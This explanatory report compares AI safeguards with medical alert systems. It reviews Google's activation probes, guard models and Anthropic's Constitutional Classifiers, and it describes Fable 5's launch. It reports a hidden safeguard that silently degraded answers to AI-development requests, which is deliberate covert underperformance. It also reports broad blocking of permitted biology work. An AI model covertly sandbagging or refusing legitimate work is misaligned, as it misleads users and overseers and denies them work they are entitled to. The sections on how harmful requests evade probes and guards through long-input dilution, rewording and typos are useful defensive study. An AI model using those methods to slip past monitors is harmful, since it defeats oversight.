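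The clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described dismissing alerts that popped up when they had opened a patient's chart for another reason. Some said that poor alerts caused them no fatigue because they had never relied on those alerts. A survey that measured only fatigue would record this as a good result, even though the alerts had no effect.

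Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues calculated that suppressing further alerts on a patient for eight hours would cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Another approach is to decide at the start how many false alerts staff can handle. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency-department model designed to produce no more than 15 a day. Tested on 93,733 later visits, including some during the 2009 flu pandemic, it caught 76% of cases with a false positive rate of 4.7%. That is about ten false alerts a day, which is manageable even if most of the model's alerts were wrong.

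### A sepsis alert that staff acted on

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. They designed it to label a patient "indeterminate" when the data look unlike anything in its training set, instead of making a guess that might cause a false alarm.

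The university introduced it in two of its emergency departments in December 2022. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient with a high score, an alert lists the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. The alert does not appear if standard sepsis treatment has already begun, or for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse answers it.

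*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch of a sepsis alert with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers estimated from earlier trends that 11.4% would have died without the alert, a difference of about 22 deaths.

The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The forecast accounted for the season and the patients' health and may well be right, but there was no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

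The staff's response is easier to establish. Nurses said they would notify a doctor for more than half of the alerts, and they closed only about 6% without an answer. This did not change over the five months. Patients whose nurses said they would notify a doctor also got antibiotics sooner, though nurses may have said this more often for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise.

In earlier tests at the same recall target, about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, which is within the range of Epic's second version. But there were only 235 alerts a month across both departments, or fewer than two per nurse. Before the launch, the hospitals had also surveyed and trained nurses, and a team of doctors had reviewed the model's output during a silent trial and had it adjusted. After the launch, the team checked recall and precision every two weeks. The model's developers were available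 throughout, and a hospital that bought the software without their help might not get the same result.

Other evidence suggests that sepsis alerts can help. A meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found a 19% lower risk of death where an alert system was in use. A review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describes a randomised trial in Thailand, a stronger design than San Diego's. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under ordinary care. But only 3 of the review's 11 studies measured patient outcomes.

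The largest study is of TREWS, another sepsis system, and covers more than 590,000 hospital visits. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. All the patients compared had alerts, so the result is better evidence for the value of a prompt response than for the value of the software. Such systems are also difficult to move between hospitals. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use the related TREWScore at a Dutch hospital and had trouble matching the patients, the input data and the definition of the illness, as they report in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*.

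### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina and can cause blindness, ran into problems in clinics. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists, so software that grades eye photographs would be valuable there. Before Google's system arrived, nurses took the photographs, made a first assessment and sent them to an ophthalmologist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system.

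An earlier test, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, all clear enough to grade. That is a reasonable way to compare software with human graders, but it cannot show how often clinics will take photographs that the software rejects.

In the clinics, poor lighting spoiled enough photographs to cause problems, because the system rejected those it classed as ungradable. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Both problems made more work for nurses, who had to retake photographs and deal with waiting patients. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs, so their judgement could not simply replace the system's.

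Rejecting a poor photograph is a sensible precaution, much like COMPOSER's labeling a patient indeterminate. In San Diego an indeterminate result causes no alert and ordinary care continues, but in Thailand an ungradable photograph was grounds for referral, so rejecting photographs took up patients' and specialists' time. AI developers face the same choice when they decide what happens to a request that a classifier can't clearly categorize.

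The system's accuracy seems to have held up. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened at Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020, and reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, poor vision or ungradable photographs. Retinal specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the study could not show how much of their time the system would save.

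## Google's misuse probes and the change from short to long inputs

Input length can affect how well an AI safeguard works, just as the mix of patients affected the model at the hospitals. A developer may pilot a probe on short chat messages and then extend it to a coding tool, where a request can arrive with several code repositories attached. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested how this change affects probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They built the probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models.

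The study informed the misuse probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini. But the study's results all come from offline tests on stored examples, so they show how a probe would have failed on long inputs, not a fall in performance that Google measured in production.

### How a probe reads activations

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, carry information about what the text means. Google's probes read these activations from a layer halfway through the model.

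The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a token's list by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to give the token a score. It then averages the scores of all the tokens in the prompt:

$$\text{prompt score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens, *x*ⱼ the activations of token *j*, and *w* the learned weights.

Probes need little extra computation because Gemini already computes the activations to answer the request, leaving only the probe's own arithmetic. A second language model used as a classifier has to process the whole prompt again, which can double the cost of a request if that model is as capable as Gemini. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models in their comparison.

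### How Google set up the test

The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless requests and 41 attacks spread over several messages. Its ordinary requests came from one Google product surface, while the ordinary requests used to choose the threshold and run the final test came from another. The researchers used only non-coding requests to choose the threshold and only coding requests in the final test. The test therefore resembled extending a safeguard to a new product where people ask for different things.

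The researchers made long harmless prompts by taking coding requests from the final test and adding public code until each prompt was close to Gemini's input limit. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, about the length of several long novels. Long attacks contained a harmful request somewhere in similar material. The researchers trained most of the probes without long examples and used none to set the thresholds.

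For each probe, the researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on the validation data, a set of examples kept apart from both training and the final test. Wrongly flagging ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and wrongly flagging a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. The validation data contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimised

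$$\frac{50 \times \text{false positive rate} + 5 \times \text{miss rate}}{55}$$

A threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and misses 12% of attacks has a weighted error of 1.55%. One that flags 1% and misses 8% has a weighted error of 1.64%, so the first would rank better even though it misses 50% more attacks. That ranking is reasonable when real attacks are rare.

The weights are still a judgement, and the researchers changed theirs once. They first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the probes missed too many, so they raised it to 5. With the higher weight, the probe they eventually selected missed 9% of short attacks instead of 17%, and flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests instead of 0.2%.

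### Most long attacks went unnoticed

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. The linear probe, which gives every token the same weight, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

Their false positive rates gave no hint of the problem. The attention probe wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests and none of the long ones, so a developer who relied on user complaints would have thought it was doing better. The overall score was not much help either. The attention probe's weighted test error was 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model used as a classifier. (Flash Lite had trouble with length too, and missed 55% of long attacks.)

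The short and long attacks were based on different harmful requests, so the comparison is not exact. The reported percentages also fit a total of about 231 long attacks, although an appendix lists 1,718. With either total, the rise in the miss rate from 10% to 88% is much too large to be chance. But prompts of 900,000 tokens are extreme, and the study does not show how the miss rate grows at the lengths most people use.

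### How averaging hides an attack

Suppose a probe flags any prompt with a score above 0. A harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +5 each, and the prompt has another 150 tokens that score −1 each. The average is

$$\frac{50 \times 5 + 150 \times (-1)}{200} = +0.5$$

and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 100,000, the average is

$$\frac{50 \times 5 + 99{,}950 \times (-1)}{100{,}000} \approx -0.997$$

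The harmful request has not changed, and the probe gives each of its tokens the same score as before. But the prompt's overall score is now almost −1, which is what a prompt with no harmful content would get. In this example, the probe stops flagging the request once the whole prompt reaches 300 tokens.

Attention delays the problem but does not remove it. If the probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the short prompt scores about +4.8. The long prompt has so many ordinary tokens that its 50 harmful ones get only 5% of the total weight, and it scores about −0.7.

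Lowering the threshold would not help much. The linear probe in the example would need a threshold below −0.997 to catch the long attack, and harmless prompts would exceed that if even a few of their tokens looked slightly suspicious.

### Why taking the maximum causes false alarms

A probe could instead use the highest token score in the prompt. The harmful request then scores +5 however much text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It has several "heads", each of which scores the tokens differently, and the probe adds together the highest score from each head.

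The drawback is that a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain one misleading token. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident. If these accidents are independent, a 200-token prompt has a 0.02% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

The paper's results show both problems:

| How the classifier reaches its score | Short harmless requests flagged | Long harmless requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
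|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, switched to the maximum after training | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
| Probe with 20 heads, trained with the maximum | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
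| Design found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The two probes that take the maximum caught every long attack, but they also flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless requests. Across the five probes that used MultiMax scoring, the false positive rate on long requests ranged from 1.85% to 82%. A team that piloted any of these five on short requests would have seen a rate below 2% and had little reason to expect such different results on long ones.

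### Better scoring rules, or longer training data

The probe the researchers selected for further tests takes a weighted average of the token scores in every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so one stray token is less likely to trigger it. With equal weights, one token scoring +5 and nine scoring −1 average −0.4, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +5, average +5. The probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless requests, although it was trained only on short text.

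Google also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best one performed about as well as the 10-token probe. According to an appendix, the search used some long prompts to score its candidates, so the best design's success on long inputs is less surprising.

Training on long prompts works too. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training chips' memory. That increase might be acceptable for a single safeguard, since the probe is a very small classifier. It is a bigger obstacle for a team that wants to try thousands of designs or must train a new probe for every model.

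Some of these results may slightly overstate how well the probes work. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data, which is sound. But they chose between designs partly on test results, so some of the winning design's lead may be luck, as with the best tutoring schemes in the earlier example. The top designs performed too similarly to tell from this study which is best.

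### Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model

A developer can also combine a probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats requests with probe scores below the lower threshold as harmless and those with scores above the upper one as harmful, and sends the rest to the language model, which classifies them.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every request. It can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

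The cascade sent 8% of cases to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. A cost of one-fiftieth fits the lower figure better, unless the uncertain requests were shorter than average. At ten million requests a day, a budget would have to cover 800,000 checks by the larger model at the higher rate, or 300,000 at the lower.

Either share could change when a developer extends the cascade. If a product for security engineers brings in three times as many uncertain requests, the larger model's bill will triple even if total traffic stays the same. A cascade also cannot correct a first stage that is wrong with high confidence. In the example above, the averaging probe gave the long attack −0.997 and would give a harmless prompt −1. Both scores would count as confident, so the cascade would never send the attack to the larger model. Google's cascade avoided this by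 starting with the 10-token probe.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own moderation. Its internal model, Safety Reasoner, reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that two related models, which anyone can download, can take so much time and computing power that they are hard to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should examine. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes later if the model finds something unsafe.

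Both measures make the expensive check affordable but less protective. Safety Reasoner cannot catch harmful content that the small classifiers fail to pass on, and a user may read a harmful answer before a background check finishes. OpenAI also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform the more expensive gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. Collecting those examples costs money too, but the developer pays for them only once, not with every request.

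### What Google's probes still miss

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that develop over several messages, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. The probes' training data included only 41 such attacks, so more examples might help. Attacks that a language model had rewritten to look less obvious got past the selected probe 42% of the time and past Flash 21% of the time. The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

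The selected probe also wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless questions about security, nearly ten times its rate for ordinary requests. Its false positive rate would therefore be much higher in a product for security professionals.

### Long inputs in other safeguards

Classifiers that read text instead of activations also have trouble with longer inputs, and at much shorter lengths than Google's probes do. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length. They tested 15 configurations, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately.

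The guards' average recall was 73% at 256 words, 61% at about 1,000, 44% at 4,000 and 23% at 32,000. It had fallen by more than a third at 4,000 words, which is not an unusual length for a report pasted into a chat. The guards' ability to recognise safe text hardly changed on average, so the false alarm rate would not have revealed the loss.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether length itself caused the drop by filling long inputs with copies of the same harmful passage. Recall fell by 18 points between 256 and 32,000 words, compared with 51 points when the rest of the input was harmless, so most of the loss came from dilution. Inside six of the guards, the share of the model's attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the surrounding text grew. This resembles the dilution in a linear probe that averages token scores, although these guards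 do not average them.

Some guards lost far more recall than others. WildGuard, a model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 86% to almost zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b handled long inputs best, falling only from 84% to 69%, but OpenAI considers it hard to run on everything. Reasoning alone does not explain its smaller drop, because two other guards that write out their reasoning lost 44 and 63 percentage points.

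One remedy is to cut the text into short blocks, check each one, and flag the whole input if any block looks unsafe. Using 128-word blocks raised six guards' average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 40 to 77 on inputs of 32,000 words. But each input then needs 256 checks. If errors are independent, a 0.1% chance of a false flag on each harmless block gives a harmless input a 23% chance of being flagged.

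The test inputs were artificial, and real long conversations may give a guard more clues than a harmful passage surrounded by encyclopedia articles. When the researchers used real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as the filler, recall on the same six guards fell by 41, 35 and 33 points respectively, which was a smaller decline but still a large one.

### Typing errors and unfamiliar languages

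Small changes to the input can also make a probe perform worse. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied a probe that reads only the activations at the end of a user's message. They added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, such as a wrong letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUC, which the sepsis studies also used, fell by only half a point, so a team that tracked AUC alone would have missed most of the drop in recall.

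The same typing errors reduced recall by less than one point for a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens. Averaging hides an attack in a long prompt, but it also makes a probe less sensitive to an odd token in a short one. A developer who replaces averaging to handle long inputs should therefore retest the probe on text with typing errors.

Even on text without typing errors, the AUC of this probe and four others fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of training. A pilot that takes its test examples from the same sources as its training data may therefore overstate how well a probe will work elsewhere. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that adding a short instruction asking the model to classify the message before the probe reads it raised AUC on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 points. Both papers are by researchers at Zenity, a security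 company, and the tests used small open models, so the size of these effects in a commercial product is uncertain.

A new language is a larger change, and a likely one when a product expands to other countries. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, reports that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English, and that English results overestimate how well the models will do in languages with less training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard, attributes this to training, since a guard may understand another language well enough but not have been trained to separate safe from unsafe text in it.

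However, English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured whether models gave unsafe answers, not how well separate classifiers worked, so it does not contradict the other two studies. Its results suggest that developers should measure safety in each language rather than assume it drops by a fixed amount outside English.

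### When the model underneath changes

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one particular model. If the developer updates that model, the same text may produce different activations, and the old probe may misclassify it. Developers therefore cannot simply move a probe to another model as they can a text classifier.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic online comments from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. They then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model, without changing the classifier. The AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier's stated confidence was above 80% for 72% of its mistakes, which would make the failure hard to notice after launch.

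The noise was meant to simulate a model update, and it was probably harsh. The researchers describe it as 2% of an embedding's length, but their formula adds noise of that size to each of the embedding's roughly 900 numbers, for a total of about 60% of its length (0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6). They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently. The result shows that a classifier can fail completely while its confidence scores stay high, but not that an ordinary update would cause this.

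Until recently, there was little evidence of how monitors perform after real model updates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier studies usually evaluated a monitor only on the model it was built for. Until a developer has tested a probe on the updated model, it is safer to treat the old error rates as out of date. Training a new probe on a few thousand short examples takes little compute, and the developer can reuse the labelled test prompts, as long as they include long ones.

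## Anthropic's misuse classifiers from prototype to general release

Google tested its probes on stored examples. Anthropic has also published figures from real traffic for its own misuse classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, covering early 2025 to September 2026. The first prototype refused almost half of all requests. Later versions refused very few and cost much less to run. In June 2026, Anthropic put a much more capable model on general release and deliberately set its classifiers to block far more.

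### How a list of rules becomes training data

The early classifiers screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Genuine requests of this kind are rare, so a developer has few real examples to train on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names the kinds of content to block and to allow. The constitution for chemical weapons, for instance, blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of common medicines and high-school chemistry.

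Anthropic turned the rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model trained to help with anything, without refusing, wrote requests that covered the categories in the constitution.
2. The model then wrote harmful and harmless answers to those requests, and a second model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
3. Anthropic had the examples translated, paraphrased and altered in other ways, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the content in any wording.
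4. It added ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors, and trained a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

The first system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scored each answer token by token, so it could stop an answer partway through.

The list of allowed topics turned out to be as important as the list of forbidden ones. Adding the harmless examples generated from it improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. These examples help because developers set a classifier's threshold to keep false positives below a limit. If the classifier can't tell harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry, they have to raise the threshold to stay within the limit, and more attacks get through.

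Rules in plain language are also quick to change. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found topics that a classifier was wrongly blocking, added them to the allowed list and retrained the classifier, which reduced the false positives. Anthropic did much the same for Claude Fable 5 in August 2026.

### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Anthropic built the prototype to be hard to get past. It invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a subject. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and according to the paper nobody found one, though Anthropic later wrote that its bounty programme had. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it impractical as a product.

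An improved version refused 1.74%. The researchers had expanded the list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. They had also made the classifiers cheaper by switching to a smaller underlying model. A third version, limited to chemical weapons, raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The narrower subject probably accounts for some of the third version's improvement. The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 additional refusals.

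On 1,000 chemistry questions from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would otherwise have answered, nine times the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues also found that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and 26% of those in GPQA, an exam written for people with graduate training.

Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks. The researchers concluded that the mistakes came from the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry, a problem that should shrink as models improve. However, a larger classifier costs more to run on every request, and the great majority of requests have nothing to do with chemistry.

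### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This made the system harder to get past, but it used 50% more compute than the first-generation design. The researchers then reduced the compute needed by using a cascade like Google's.

Anthropic's first cascade used a small classifier to check all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. Each check by the small classifier took about a third as much compute as a check by the larger one, so 100 requests took as much compute as 33 + 10 = 43 large checks. The first stage used more than three-quarters of that. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads Claude's activations. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so 100 requests take about as much compute as 5.5 large checks, an eighth of the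 previous figure.

| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | Serious failures found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

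The first two systems had lower refusal rates in wide use than in testing, so on this measure they did better. The researchers set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That comparison is weak because the 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations caused by a classifier for chemical weapons alone, while the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged by a different system. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt first-generation design, but slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The probe by itself was more likely to flag harmless science questions. The evidence for the reduction in compute is much stronger.

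The 0.05% figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored a month of live traffic from December 2025 without blocking anything. This is a good way to count flags, but it can't show how users would respond to refusals or whether attackers would adapt.

There is less evidence about what the system misses. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version and found one serious failure, meaning a method that worked on at least six of eight test questions. The first-generation design had 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version may well be harder to get past, but one failure is too few to be sure, and Anthropic changed the rewards and some of the questions between tests.

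### From selected defenders to the general public

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, because it considered the model too good at hacking for general release. On 9 June it released to everyone Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with classifiers to block its most dangerous uses.

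The April release piloted the model more than its safeguards. Anthropic had chosen the users, which provided much of the protection. On general release, the classifiers had to provide that protection instead. The first users also worked in cybersecurity, so their experience could show little about how a biology classifier would handle requests from a pharmacist or a student.

Anthropic also widened the classifiers' coverage. Earlier ones had blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but the company no longer considered that enough for a model as capable as Fable 5. The new classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said it had deliberately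 made the safeguards cautious and that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

A limit of 5% of sessions is 100 times the 0.05% of queries that the successor system had refused. Some of the difference arises because a session can contain many queries. Anthropic had also decided to block whole subjects, so the higher figure is not evidence that the classifiers had become less accurate.

### Why "under 5% of sessions" told specialists so little

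Most people who use an AI model are not asking about biology or hacking. Suppose that 4,000 of every 100,000 sessions concern these subjects, and that the fallback is triggered in 90% of them and in 0.5% of the other 96,000. The total would be 3,600 + 480 = 4,080 fallbacks, or about 4% of sessions. Anthropic's statement would be true, but a biologist would still be moved to the weaker model nine times out of ten. Biologists' actual experience was probably similar, since Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

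The 5% also differs from the false positive rate because Anthropic counted sessions instead of requests and included correct flags as well as wrong ones. A false positive rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. Blocking a question about lab results is an error if the rule is to block help with weapons. If the rule is to block biology, the classifier has done what its developer asked, and any mistake is in the rule.

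Anthropic later published one comparison that gives an idea of how much the blocking hinders users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, are the same model with different safeguards. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, and Mythos scores 60.9%. Fable's stricter safeguards may therefore lower its score by about five points, though some of the difference could be chance. The effect on biology research would presumably be much larger.

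*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

### A safeguard that users could not see

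Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to make answers worse, without telling the user, when a request appeared to be aimed at developing an advanced language model. Understanding AI found this on page 13 of the model's system card, the document that describes its testing. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the practice "appalling", and others objected that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model.

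Anthropic gave in within two days. Flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives.

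That last claim would have been hard for anyone outside the company to test. Users who don't know that a safeguard has affected their answer can't report a mistake, so complaints would have stayed low whatever the error rate.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic said users should see far fewer of them on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology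 research.

The 85% reduction is an average across Anthropic's products and covers only fallbacks related to biology. The update's effect on a product's users therefore depends on what share of that product's fallbacks concerned biology before the update. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 fallbacks in a chat service are about biology, but only 100 of every 1,000 in a programming tool, where most of the rest are about cybersecurity. Cutting the biology fallbacks by 85% removes 510 of every 1,000 fallbacks in the chat service (51%) but only 85 in the programming tool (8.5%). A developer who piloted the update only on the chat service would badly overestimate how much it would help programmers.

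The scope of the 85% figure is also unclear. In August, Anthropic used it for the drop in all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The drop across all biology requests, including those from professional researchers, may have been smaller.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. But it doesn't give the miss rate, the share of harmful requests the classifier fails to block, which is the most important missing number. The miss rate can't be worked out from the fall in fallbacks. Suppose that ten of a million biology requests are harmful, and that the old classifier blocks 950,000 requests and the new one 142,500, which is 85% fewer. If the new classifier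 caught only six of the harmful requests instead of all ten, the total blocked would change by just four.

Anthropic describes two changes that would have different effects on how many harmful requests the classifier misses. The classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which need not increase misses. Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, the band of very probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Any harmful request disguised well enough to fall in the removed part of that margin would now get an answer. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 85% came from each change.

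Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's new cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, and that Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. It attributes part of this to a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software. The policy change may be the right decision, and it helps people who defend systems, but allowing requests that used to be forbidden reduces flags without making the classifier more accurate.

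### Was it right to launch with broad blocking?

Anthropic defends launching Fable 5 with these classifiers by saying that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. The August update came 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. A biologist who fell back to Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than if Anthropic had waited, and programmers and writers got the new model two months earlier.

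Launching first may even have sped up the fix. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and real users ask questions that no test set includes.

The critics also have a good case. Anthropic blocked biology and medicine most heavily, though it says these are the fields where AI could do the most good. When it announced the restriction, it cited an average that made the restriction sound minor. Its hidden safeguard on AI development also gave people a reason to doubt its other assurances.

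A classifier that is strict with harmless requests can still miss harmful ones. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the model was temporarily suspended because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity protections. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on those protections before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

A broad launch seems defensible for a harm this severe if the developer narrows the blocking soon afterwards, as Anthropic did for everyday biology. The case would be stronger if Anthropic published its miss rate before and after each change, which it could do for a private test set without helping attackers.

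### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks in Codex

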